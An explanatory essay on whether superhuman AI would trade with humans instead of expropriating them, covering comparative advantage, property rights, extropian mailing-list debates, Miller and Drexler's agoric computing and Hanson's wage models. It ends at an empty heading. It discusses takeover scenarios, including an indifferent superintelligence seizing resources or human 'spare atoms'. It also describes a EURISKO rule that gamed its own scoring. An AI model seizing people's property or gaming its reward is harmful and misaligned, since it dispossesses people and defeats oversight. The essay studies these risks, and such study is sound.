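# Trade, comparative advantage and property rights as reasons to expect peace with superhuman AI

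## What the argument claims and the economics it uses

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means an AI better than any human at nearly every task. According to one economic argument, people can expect to live safely beside such AIs because the AIs would gain more by trading with humans and obeying the law than by taking what humans own. Futurists and economists developed this argument between the late 1980s and the 2000s, partly on the email list of a small movement called the extropians.

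The extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Their name was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* dates the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, to 1988 and the founding of the Extropy Institute by Max More and Tom Morrow to 1992. Many people first met transhumanist ideas on the Institute's mailing list, where the economist Robin Hanson was a regular. The movement's politics were mostly libertarian. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described a group that wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. One of its original principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that rules and institutions can grow out of many people's separate dealings without anyone designing them. More later replaced it with "open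 society", but More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, still declared a preference for "bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion". People who thought about human society this way could readily apply the same ideas to relations with intelligent machines.

In its simplest form, the argument is that a superhuman machine will have its own aims and need resources to pursue them. Humans own resources and can do useful work. Even if the machine is better than humans at every kind of work, it can get more of what it wants by paying them to do some of the work. Force uses up resources, people stop making things they expect to lose, and a machine that breaks property law weakens rules that protect its own holdings from other machines. The argument concludes that a machine that reasons well will buy what it wants from humans instead of taking it by force.

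### Interests rather than kindness

That reasoning does not require the machine to like people. When another member of the list predicted that superintelligences would use humanity for spare atoms, Sandberg (1999) replied in *SI Comparative Advantage* that it makes economic sense to keep even "lesser" creatures in one's economy.

This argument for optimism differs from the belief that intelligence brings benevolence. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, includes the view that superintelligent systems will be kind to humans and will not form goals that nobody programmed into them. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, stated in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting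 means to ends. A machine could have superhuman skill at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis holds even if there are objective moral facts that would move any fully rational being, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, but it is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness.

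The trade argument can accept all of this. It needs the machine to be good at fitting means to ends, as Bostrom's definition says it is. Like Bostrom's case for worry, it also assumes that resources are useful for nearly any goal. A sand counter wants computers and energy, and it buys them from humans if that costs less than seizing them. The economist Thompson (2025) models this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* with a machine that gives human welfare no weight. The machine wants zinc to make paperclips, humans own the zinc, and the machine's incentives determine whether it pays or steals.

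Bostrom also allows that promoting human welfare might, in some circumstances, be the machine's best way to reach its own goal. But he warns that the machine would start harming people as soon as circumstances changed and harming them served that goal better. Anyone who expects peace because it serves the machine's interests therefore has to show that its incentives favor peace and how long they will keep doing so.

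### Comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make more of it than another producer can from the same inputs. It has a comparative advantage if it can make the good at a lower opportunity cost, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make it. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates the difference with a master weaver and an apprentice. The master is better at every task, including winding bobbins. But an hour spent winding is an hour away from the loom, where only the master can keep up the pace the merchant wants. The apprentice therefore has the comparative advantage in winding and does it all day.

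Suppose a machine can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 meals in an hour, and a human can make 1 chip or 10 meals. Meals stand for anything the machine might want from people. The machine is a thousand times better at making chips and a hundred times better at making meals. To make one meal, the machine gives up one chip it could have made in the same time, while the human gives up only a tenth of a chip. Both are better off if they trade at any rate between a tenth of a chip and one chip per meal.

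Suppose the price is half a chip per meal. The human cooks 10 meals in an hour and sells them for 5 chips, but could have made only 1 chip in that time. The machine gets the 10 meals for 5 chips, whereas cooking them itself would have meant making 10 fewer chips.

| After one hour | Without trade | With trade at half a chip per meal |
|---|---|---|
| The human has | 1 chip | 5 chips |
| The machine has | 990 chips and 10 meals | 995 chips and 10 meals |
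| Both together have | 991 chips and 10 meals | 1,000 chips and 10 meals |

The nine extra chips are the gains from trade, meaning what the two sides get by trading beyond what they could get alone. Four go to the human, whose income rises fivefold. Five go to the machine, which is 0.5% of its hourly output, or 18 seconds of its time. If the price were lower, close to a tenth of a chip per meal, the machine would get nearly all nine and the human would do hardly better than by working alone. Comparative advantage determines the range the price must fall in, and bargaining or competition determines where in that range it falls.

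The saving also depends on how many humans there are per machine. A hundred such humans could cook 1,000 meals an hour. If a machine could use that many, buying them at the same price would save it 500 chips, half of everything it could make. With a hundred machines to every human, the saving per machine is close to zero. Software is easy to copy, so the second case deserves at least as much attention as the first.

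The reasoning comes from the English economist Ricardo (1817), who supposed in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that a certain quantity of cloth took 100 workers a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a quantity of wine took 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at making both. Yet if England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 people instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90. Hibbert (1999), in *Re: SI Comparative Advantage*, applied the result to machines, arguing that even a party that is best in every market does better if the weaker ones keep producing where their disadvantage is smallest.

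The result holds only under certain conditions, which matter more for trade with machines than for trade in wine. Opportunity costs have to differ. If the machine learned to cook 10,000 meals an hour and still made only 1,000 chips, it would give up a tenth of a chip for each meal, the same as the human, and no price would benefit both. Dealing with people must also take little of the machine's time. The machine in the example gains 18 seconds' worth of production for each hour a human works, so if ordering, checking and collecting the meals takes longer than that, it will not trade.

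The two parties must also be able to make a deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) replied to Hibbert that chimpanzees are not known for working as janitors. *Comparative Advantage and AI*, a more recent and more hopeful essay, offers a possible explanation. People would gladly feed mosquitoes in return for not being bitten, but this trade never happens because mosquitoes cannot make agreements, not because humans are more powerful. If so, the chimpanzee comparison is weaker than it looks, since humans can talk, sign contracts and keep them. It would still apply to some extent if machines think so fast that waiting for a human's reply is a serious drawback.

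Ricardo recognised that the result also depends on capital and labour not moving freely between countries. If English capital and labour could move freely to Portugal, he wrote, England's capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if the wine and the cloth were both made there. Capital stayed at home because wealth held abroad was insecure and people were reluctant to leave the country of their birth. The less productive country keeps its place in the trade because its inputs stay put. Yudkowsky's message to the list made the corresponding point about machines, that the result fails if the worst producers are using resources that the best producers could use better. Humans occupy land and use energy and materials, and a superhuman machine could do more with all three. In ordinary economic life, a mediocre farmer keeps a field because the farmer owns it, and a better farmer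 has to buy or rent it.

### Property rights

*Property Rights and Economic Development* (Besley and Ghatak, 2010) describes a property right as the right to use an asset or draw income from it. The right usually includes selling the asset, giving it away or renting it out, and private owners can legally exclude everyone else. Such rights are worth little unless someone enforces them. Expropriation means taking an owner's resources without agreed payment, by force or by law.

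The trade argument relies on property rights in two ways. Exchange presupposes them, because nobody pays for what is free to take. They also affect how much there is to exchange, since owners who expect theft invest less. Besley and Ghatak show why with a farmer who chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into a field. The crop, of size *A*, comes in with probability √*e* and otherwise fails. With probability *τ* somebody takes it. The farmer weighs the crop he can expect to keep, (1 − *τ*)*A*√*e*, against the effort it costs him, and the best choice works out as

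*e* = ((1 − *τ*)*A*/2)²

which gives an expected harvest of (1 − *τ*)*A*²/2. Let *A* be 2. With no danger of theft the farmer puts in an effort of 1 and expects a harvest of 2. With an even chance of theft, effort drops to a quarter and the expected harvest to 1. If theft is certain, the farmer plants nothing and the thief finds an empty field. Besley and Ghatak also let the farmer spend effort on guarding the crop, and where working hours are short, time spent on guarding comes out of time spent on growing.

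Farmers in Akwapim, Ghana, behave much as the model predicts. Land there regains fertility when left fallow, but people outside the local networks of power are much more likely to lose a field while it is fallow. *The profits of power* (2008) found that farmers with insecure tenure invested far less in soil fertility. Powerful people, whose claims were safer, invested more and had higher yields.

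How far this carries over to an AI depends on what the AI wants. The farmer in the model decides how hard to work before he knows whether a thief will come, so fear of theft can lead him to grow a smaller crop. Ore, sunlight and finished factories already exist, and an owner's fear of losing them doesn't reduce how much there is to take. The farmer's example therefore gives an AI good reason to leave owners secure if it wants a steady supply of goods that people produce, but much less reason not to seize existing resources such as zinc ore.

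### Four claims

Someone who says that comparative advantage will keep humans safe from superhuman machines is making four claims at once:

1. There are gains from trade between humans and the machines.
2. Trading brings the machines more than taking would.
3. The human share of the gains is enough to live on.
4. All of this stays true as the machines improve.

Ricardo's theorem establishes only that gains from trade exist, and even that depends on the conditions about costs and communication set out above.

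The theorem does not cover theft, because Ricardo's countries choose between trading and making the goods at home, and neither can take the other's goods. A machine that seized the 10 meals instead of trading for them would keep its 5 chips. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* therefore treats the theory as predicting mutual benefit under certain conditions, and doubts that they would hold with a superintelligence. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, comparative advantage would lead a machine to trade with people who already have some protection, but does not provide that protection.

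The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn a living. It compares a person who trades with the same person working alone, on the same land and with the same tools. Someone who would starve working alone can gain from trade and still earn less than a subsistence wage, the pay that just covers what a person needs to stay alive. Optimists concede this. When a reader of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, the author agreed, and described the case for decent wages as plausible and supported by history rather than a mathematical deduction. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built a tool showing how humans would still have useful things to do beside AIs much better than they are at everything, also acknowledged that this is not enough to ensure human flourishing.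 If wages fall too low, people might live on rents and dividends, but only if they own assets and the machines don't steal them.

Trade based on comparative advantage may not last. Ricardo wrote that trade must cease at once if England finds a good enough way of making its own wine. Trade can continue if an improvement leaves opportunity costs unchanged, but one side may gain less from it. If the machine in the example becomes ten times faster at both tasks, the human still earns 5 chips an hour, but the machine's gain falls from 0.5% of its output to 0.05%, which is worth less than two seconds of its time per hour. Demand can also disappear. In the same exchange on the list, Bradbury (1999) observed that somebody surely has a comparative advantage in making flint spearheads, but no company making them was joining Amazon on the stock market. Before he finished his own message, Hibbert began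 to suspect that he was relying on "old-fashioned static economics" and that, over a long enough time, competition might remove the least productive producers from the population. He gave biological beings as an example.

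## The extropian case for trading with smarter machines

Sandberg and Hibbert could put the case for trade in a few lines because readers of the extropians list had heard for years that markets let very different minds work together. Much of that thinking came from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on spontaneous order, which More (1991) brought to readers of *Extropy* in *Order Without Orderers*. A *Wired* profile quoted in The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* listed "spontaneous order" in place of legal structures imposed by the state among the extropian movement's goals.

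More's examples of such order include crystals, languages, living species and markets. In each, many separate elements follow the same rules and produce an unplanned pattern. The rules of a market are property rights, which for More begin with each person's ownership of their own body and life. These rights forbid people to attack, rob or defraud one another, and anyone who does owes the victim restitution. More thought a market could survive a good deal of rule-breaking but would become chaotic if there were too many breaches or they affected something vital, such as the money supply. He left open whether enforcing the rules requires a state.

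More's objection to planning was that a planner would need to learn what every producer knows. Some producers will refuse to tell, and others can't, because much skill consists of habits that people can't put into words. Official statistics are also out of date by the time anyone can use them. Prices avoid these problems. A baker who finds a cheaper way of baking can charge less, and customers respond without learning how she does it. More believed that planners would fail however much data-processing power they had.

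If he was right, a superhuman machine would also do better by letting people use their own knowledge and buying the results than by directing them. But two of the obstacles he names, that people may refuse to share what they know or be unable to explain it, apply only when the machine has to ask. A machine that could learn what a baker cannot explain by watching her closely would have less reason to buy her bread. The argument from knowledge therefore supports trade with humans as long as they know useful things that machines cannot easily find out.

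### Software that owns property and hires people

More took part of his account from three papers that Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published in 1988. Miller was a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Drexler, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was already known for proposing to build machines molecule by molecule. They wanted computers to run as markets and called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace.

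The operating systems of the time divided processor time and memory by fixed rules. *Markets and Computation* compares the programmer who writes those rules to a central planner, who cannot know how much each task is worth at each moment. Programmers had already given up central planning of data. As programs grew, one part kept altering data that another part relied on, so programmers began to write software as separate "objects" whose contents no other object can read or change, a practice known as encapsulation. Miller and Drexler thought computer scientists had reinvented property rights, and they wanted to extend those rights to the machine's resources.

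In their design, whoever owns a machine charges objects for processor time and storage. Each object passes its costs on to the objects it serves, perhaps with a royalty for its author, and the user at the end of the chain pays for everything. An object needs very little information about the rest of the system. If it can sell its service for more than its inputs cost, others value what it makes more than what it uses up. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) works out some of the mechanisms, including auctions for processor time.

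Miller and Drexler expected this market to connect with the human one. People would write objects and collect royalties. An object might detect a shortage of hardware, lease space and buy more hardware as an investment. Once an object could judge the quality of a job, it could also hire humans, for instance to solve a problem that required human knowledge or insight. The idea of software employing people was in print eleven years before Sandberg's message to the list.

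An object that hires a human for this reason is buying something it lacks. Comparative advantage is a different reason, since it would lead a machine to hire people even for work it does better itself. The first reason is easier to understand, but it may not last. *Markets and Computation* predicts that knowledge will spread and that competition will push the price of any knowledge-based service down towards the cost of computing it. A human expert who sold advice to machines would face the same pressure. Human workers would also compete with specialised software, which, as the paper notes, can multiply almost instantly when there is more work to do.

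The paper also explains why even an enthusiast for markets should expect machines to do many things for themselves. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient. He answered that trading has its own costs, such as finding a partner, negotiating, keeping accounts and checking that the other side is honest. When an exchange is small, these costs exceed the gain, and giving an order inside the firm is cheaper. Miller and Drexler therefore foresaw "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Likewise, a machine that gains only a few seconds' worth of production from an hour of human cooking would have to buy its meals in bulk for the trade to be worthwhile.

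In their discussion of artificial intelligence, Miller and Drexler gave a better reason to expect a clever machine to trade with people. They argued that human society is already more intelligent than any person. If one person could do everything the computer industry does, we would call them a superhuman genius. A new machine that outthought every human being might still know and do much less than all of them together, and so would gain a great deal by trading with them. This argument is strongest for a single machine that is only somewhat better than a person, because a million such machines could divide the work and trade among themselves.

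### Trade and predation

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler 1988) comes closer to the question of peace between unequal traders. It asks why animals eat each other while firms mostly buy and sell, and begins with a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In the game, two dealers agree to swap goods by leaving bags in separate places, and each may cheat by leaving an empty one. If both leave full bags, each scores 3 points. If both cheat, each scores 1. If only one cheats, the cheat scores 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single exchange, each dealer does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

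Axelrod had computer programs play this game repeatedly against each other. The winner, "tit for tat", starts honestly and then copies whatever the other player did last. Miller and Drexler ran their own simulation with games of 200 rounds, in which tit for tat met "suckers", who are always honest, and "con men", who always cheat. The payoffs imply these scores for one game:

| Score of | against a sucker | against tit for tat | against a con man |
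|---|---|---|---|
| a sucker | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| tit for tat | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| a con man | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

Players who scored well had more copies in the next generation. Con men did very well at first, but died out once they had eliminated the suckers. This happened because, as the table shows, a lone con man outscores tit for tat only if about half or more of the other players are suckers. In a population of con men, tit-for-tat players outscore the con men once they make up more than about one player in 400, because they earn so much from each other.

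More used the same tournament to predict that people who lived for centuries would behave better, because they would expect to meet again and computer networks would make it hard for a cheat to start afresh in another town. He wrote about humans and their enhanced descendants, some of whom he thought might become new species, and he expected everyone to benefit as long as nobody interfered with anyone else's path. But Axelrod's players are equals. When tit for tat retaliates, a cheat's score for a round drops from 5 points to 1, a bigger loss than the 3 points his cheating takes from an honest player. The result gives a player no reason to expect cooperation if the other side would hardly notice its retaliation.

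Miller and Drexler relied on retaliation, but they also compared the rules that govern nature with those that govern markets. In nature, physical law is the only limit, and an animal can take another's body by force. Predators evolve better teeth, prey evolve better armour, and both sides waste effort on the contest. Trees also waste effort by growing tall trunks that shade their neighbours, when a low carpet of moss would use the sunlight just as well. In a market whose rules forbid seizure, the only way to get something is to offer something for it. Those who do well there are productive sellers and wary buyers.

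Safety then depends on how firmly the rules hold. Human law catches and punishes thieves after the event, whereas encapsulation prevents the theft, and objects inside such a system "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light". A simple program is therefore safe beside a brilliant one, because no amount of cleverness can get past the encapsulation. This is the most complete of the early arguments for peace between unequal minds, and it does not require the stronger mind to gain anything from sparing the weaker.

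Miller and Drexler did not assume that programs would behave well by nature. They described EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb, scored how interesting they were and gave more processing time to those with high scores. One rule reached the top score by listing itself as a creator of any other rule that did well. Lenat dealt with such problems by making some of the judging rules unchangeable. Miller and Drexler proposed making every rule pay for its processing time in a currency that no rule could create. A group of rules that rewarded only each other would then run out of money, because it would have to pay for processing time without earning anything from outside the group.

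Their market leaves weaker participants exposed to fraud and bankruptcy. No simple rule can prevent fraud, because the system would have to understand every promise an object might make and recognise when the object had broken it. Buyers have to protect themselves by being careful, taking their business elsewhere after a bad deal and consulting agencies that track reputations. A human buying from a much cleverer machine would find it hard to be careful enough. Miller and Drexler could treat bankruptcy lightly because software, unlike people, does not suffer when it runs out of money. People who owned their land and energy could go on trading with each other even if machines wanted nothing from them, but people who had to rent such things from machines would be in the same position as EURISKO's self-rewarding rules.

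The protection also applies only inside the computer. Anyone who can open the machine can copy or alter what is inside, so *Markets and Computation* suggests keeping valuable software in guarded vaults or in sealed boxes with sensors that erase the decryption key if anyone tries to break in. Human bodies, houses and mines have no such defence. In the physical world, the only unbreakable rules between a person and a machine are the laws of physics, which allow predation. Miller and Drexler noted that "talking primates" had nevertheless moved from predation to trade by setting up laws, courts and banks. The early case for trade between humans and machines assumes that such institutions would still work when one party was far more capable than the people enforcing the rules.

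### The 1998 symposium on the singularity

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the singularity and thought that nobody could foresee what lay beyond it. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Eight of the contributors' comments later became a book chapter with the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

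Most contributors were more interested in how fast change would come than in whether machines would respect property. Trade came up as a reason to expect slower change. In his comment, Max More accepted that superhuman intelligence was coming but said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines before it could change much, and would have to wait for experiments to finish and slow organisations to act. He doubted that even a few such minds would speed up the economy much.

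More expected machines to cooperate because they could not get far alone, an argument that does not rely on comparative advantage. His optimism therefore depends on how long machines need help. He said that physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. A machine that already had capable robots could build and test things without human help.

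Sandberg used comparative advantage in his contribution, a year before he raised it against the prediction about spare atoms. He asked whether the groups that led in technology would pull further ahead until one dominated everyone else. He thought trade would work against this. An advanced group would do better by specialising and buying the rest from less advanced groups, and the more it taught them, the better customers and partners they would become. But he also saw that people with advanced knowledge might trade it mostly with each other, which could have the opposite effect.

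Sandberg had another reason to doubt that anyone would break away. As knowledge grows, each project needs more kinds of specialist, and a small group will not have them all unless it hires enough people to become a large one. He asked how large a group would have to be to go on developing indefinitely without outside help, and guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. The case for trade depends on the answer, because machines have a strong reason to keep humanity going if the group must include billions of people, but very little reason if a few thousand copies of one program, each trained in a different field, would be enough.

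Sandberg then listed the conditions under which a new technology would give its first owner unlimited power. No other technology could counter it, even by means as simple as hiding. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to stop rivals from developing anything similar, and able to detect their attempts. The owner would also have to be willing to use it, even though desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. He wrote that nuclear weapons had failed this test. He thought superintelligence would probably fail it too, because research teams would be competing and early prototypes would exist before the finished version.

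Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether there would be anyone to trade with. Bostrom wrote that economic reasoning should help predict how several independent, competing agents would behave after the singularity, but suspected that there might not be several. Yudkowsky expected none of the principles behind human society to survive, including game theory. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent. At the time he welcomed the singularity whatever it did to people, and said he did not know whether it would improve humanity or take it apart for "spare atoms". The case for trade depends on gains from exchange and the threat of rivals, and neither would exist if only one agent remained.

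The symposium contained much less about law. Alexander Chislenko hoped for a society of minds that would coordinate without coercion, and called for more research on contracts and on systems with many agents. In the discussion on the list, Damien Sullivan borrowed a comparison from Vinge's fiction, in which advanced civilisations trade products that others cannot make for raw materials and art. Sullivan wrote that Western countries did the same because reliable contracts and secure property let them organise on a larger scale. In that comparison, law makes the stronger side productive but does not necessarily stop it from taking the weaker side's raw materials. Hanson later addressed the legal question in his argument for relying on shared law, and wages in his economic models.

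### The thread of August 1999

In the written record, the argument that comparative advantage gives superintelligences a reason to spare humans appears mainly in one conversation on the extropians list, between 16 and 27 August 1999. About ten people took part, and only Sandberg and Hibbert used the principle to argue that weaker producers would keep a place beside superintelligences. This is too little evidence to show that most extropians believed the argument. The archives of SL4, a later list about superintelligence, and of extropy-chat, the original list's successor, may contain more.

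The conversation grew out of a debate about free will. The member who had predicted that superintelligences would grind humanity up for spare atoms was Julian Assange, whom Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* identifies as the future founder of WikiLeaks. Sandberg quoted his evolutionary argument that superintelligences that wanted to control the material on which minds run would multiply, and the others would become food. Assange called expecting anything else "nothing short of religious faith". A few greedy superintelligences would be enough for his prediction to hold, if greed helped them spread.

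Sandberg replied by asking about the law of comparative advantage, and another member, Brent Allsop, asked what that was. J. R. Molloy gave the textbook explanation. Daniel Ust knew the idea as the "law of association" of the economist Ludwig von Mises, and illustrated it with a lawyer who types twice as fast as her secretary. The lawyer earns $200 an hour practicing law, and the secretary earns $12 an hour. Typing that would take the lawyer an hour takes the secretary two and costs $24, so the lawyer is $176 better off if she spends that hour on legal work and leaves the typing to the secretary.

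Ust also relayed a socialist's objection that nobody had proved the law for more than two parties. Ust answered that a market consists mostly of dealings between two parties at a time. This may be an adequate defence of the theorem, but third parties matter a great deal to the secretary. If a machine offers to type for a dollar an hour, the lawyer still gains from trade, but she gains more from the machine than from the secretary. The secretary then has to find other work or charge less than a dollar.

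Sandberg's message of 17 August went beyond comparative advantage. He disliked the "instant god" scenario, in which the first AI or upload improves itself so quickly that it can decide everyone's future. He expected improvement to take a long time, with each rising mind too busy to do everything itself. While designing its new "cognitive core", for example, a mind might hire someone else to write its new personality and pay with the old core. The result would be a range of minds, from the most powerful to the "ants", all connected by business. An entity at the top would hesitate to eat people because it would have rivals and partners nearly as strong as itself, and economic ties to those far below.

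This argument is stronger than comparative advantage alone because it gives the most capable mind something to fear as well as something to gain. It assumes that minds will improve slowly enough for others to keep up, and that those of nearly equal ability will object when one of them preys on the weak. Sandberg gave reasons for the first assumption. His only support for the second was economic ties, which would protect the weak in proportion to their value as suppliers and customers.

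Rob Harris answered Assange without using economics. He wrote that enhanced humans would have to choose their own motives, that they would do so from a human point of view, and that few humans would choose to become what Assange described. He conceded that the human influence would shrink each time the new minds chose again. Unlike Sandberg's answer, his depends on what the minds want, and it applies more readily to people who have enhanced themselves than to a machine that somebody else has built.

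Robert Bradbury pictured superintelligences as objects with the mass of stars, scattered across the galaxy. In his first message he expected their advantages to differ with the size of their star, the materials around it and their place in the galactic communications network, and he expected them to divide resources by negotiation and contract. Sandberg added advantages of skill and personality, and mentioned the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea that superintelligences might trade methods for solving difficult problems. All of these trades were between superintelligences, though Moravec elsewhere proposed taxing robot companies to support humans. Bradbury's superintelligences negotiated over "food resources", and he did not discuss what would happen to anyone who lived on those resources but had no part in the negotiations.

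Hibbert corrected Bradbury's account of comparative advantage on 25 August. Bradbury accepted the theorem but objected that it ignored time. People pay about $10 to have a parcel arrive a day sooner. A superintelligence that could carry out 10^42 instructions a second would lose years of computing while it waited for an answer from another star, and could usually work out the answer itself in that time. He asked whether Spain would have paid for Columbus's voyages if bringing back the spices had taken as long as 142 trips around the world. A distant seller might still do business if it had something extremely rare, or could sell the same result to a hundred billion customers. The slow replies of humans on the same planet as a machine would cause a milder form of the same problem.

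In a message to Yudkowsky, Bradbury added that superintelligences would have little besides designs to sell, since moving matter between stars costs too much. A buyer could work out a design on its own, and the seller could do little to stop others using it, because the galaxy has no patent law. He concluded that there would be little trade apart from news and gossip. Another participant, whom Bradbury quoted on 27 August, objected that a fast mind might prefer to buy a design even if inventing it took only a millisecond. Bradbury's point about patents applies more widely, since even equals have little reason to trade in goods that nobody can protect.

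Hibbert made the thread's strongest claim for comparative advantage but quickly qualified it. He suspected that competition might remove biological producers, which is close to Assange's prediction. Assange expected the greedy to eat everyone else, while Hibbert wondered whether the less productive might fail to keep up. Hibbert still maintained that at any moment each producer should look for the work in which its disadvantage was smallest. That advice is sound for a producer already in the market, but it does not show that the producer will be able to stay there.

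Yudkowsky replied to him within the hour with the objection about resources that better producers could use. He returned to it years later in an essay quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. He observed that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth enough to cover their upkeep.

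## Whether human work would still pay enough to live on

The same worry about human workers had appeared in *Extropy* five years before that thread, in Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson supposed that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone can write an equally clever program from scratch. Such a copy, called an upload, would run as software and behave as the original person did. Hanson argued against delaying uploads because he expected them to make the world as a whole much richer. He also expected them to push wages far down for both ordinary humans and uploads.

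### Workers made by copying

His example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with her skills but none of her possessions. She agrees if a contract lawyer's pay would give the copy a life worth living. When pay is well above that level, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. Lawyers who reason this way keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest amount any of them will accept. Most uploads might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones could fill the profession. There would be more contract lawyers than before, many of them copies of one person, and many human contract lawyers would have lost their jobs.

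A human child takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of an uploaded mind can start work at once. The number of workers can therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers for them, and faster than total wealth. Hanson thought lenders would look for capable people willing to work hard for little, and that copies of these people would soon outnumber everyone else's. Pay would keep falling until poorer uploads worked so much worse that they could no longer cover their costs.

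This subsistence wage for software is far below the human one. Hanson sketched an upload 7 millimetres tall that thought and moved about 260 times as fast as a person and used about 16 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts, so the upload would need less than a thousandth of the energy for the same amount of thinking. He expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies. Comparative advantage still applies, so people can look for the work at which uploads have the smallest lead, but their pay depends on how little an upload will accept for doing it.

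### Hanson's growth model

Hanson put the idea into mathematics in 1998. On 30 September, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), he told the extropians' list that wages could "fall as fast as computer prices do". Sandberg and Hibbert appealed to comparative advantage on the same list eleven months later. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, traced the concern back to Ricardo, who had recognised by 1821 that machines able to replace workers could dramatically affect wages.

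In the simplest version of the model, the economy's output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about a quarter of 1%. Because the inputs multiply, more computers make each worker more productive, so ordinary computers complement human labour and raise wages.

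Intelligent machines instead count as labour in the equation. Labour is *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is the number of humans and *U* is the number of machines that can do human work. Adding one of these machines therefore lowers each worker's pay, just as adding a human worker would.

The price of computers determines which kind of machine investors buy. While computers are expensive, a machine earning a human wage would not repay its cost, so *U* is zero and wages rise with output per person. Eventually computers become so cheap that an intelligent machine earns its owner as much as an ordinary computer does. From then on investors buy both, and a human can earn no more than a machine doing the same work. Competition sets that amount at

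wage = (*I* + *d*) × *P*

where *P* is the price of the machine, *I* is the interest rate and *d* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The owner has to earn interest on the money spent and make up for the machine's loss of value. Suppose a machine that can replace one worker costs $100,000, interest is 15% and prices fall at a rate of 35% a year, which halves them every two years. The machine must earn $50,000 a year, so a human can earn $50,000 too. Two years later the figure is $25,000, and after ten years it is about $1,600.

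The economy grows much faster once this happens. If general technology improves at rate *a* and the human population grows at rate *h*, the model's steady growth rate is

*g* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*d*) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson chose values he considered conservative. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumed annual growth of 1% in technology and 1.5% in population, with computer prices halving every two years. Without intelligent machines, the economy grows by (0.01 + 0.00375 + 0.0069)/0.48, or 4.3% a year. With them, computers make up nearly the whole workforce, so labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, and growth rises to (0.01 + 0.0936)/0.23, or 45% a year.

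Hanson also considered services that people might buy only from humans, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. He gave this work an exponent of 0.05.

| | Yearly growth | Economy doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans can do human work | 4.3% | 16 years | rise with output per person |
| Machines can do all of it | 45% | 18 months | halve every two years |
| Customers insist on humans for some of it | about 31% | 27 months | rise with output per person |

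Wages therefore depend heavily on whether there is still work that customers will accept only from humans. In the last case, human workers receive a much smaller share of output, but output grows so fast that within six years they earn as much as before.

In a more realistic version of the model, machines take over one job after another. Hanson later described it for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He pictured tasks as a landscape, with the highest ground being the work where humans have the greatest advantage, such as gourmet cooking or elite hairdressing. Machines do everything below sea level, and the sea rises as they get cheaper or smarter. Each time machines take over a task, humans lose some jobs, but the remaining human tasks become more valuable. For example, when machines began assembling most cars in the 1920s, car designers earned more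 and saddle makers earned less.

In the equations, a human's wage is a machine's wage multiplied by the human advantage in the job where the two are equally cost-effective. Machine wages keep falling, but the advantage grows as humans move into jobs that machines do less well, so human wages can rise for a long time. If the advantage has a limit, human wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. Machines could take over jobs quickly. Hanson supposed that, with jobs ranked by human advantage, the advantage was three times as great at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. He wrote in the 2008 article that if machines took over every kind of job, most humans could not live on what they earned.

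### Living on capital

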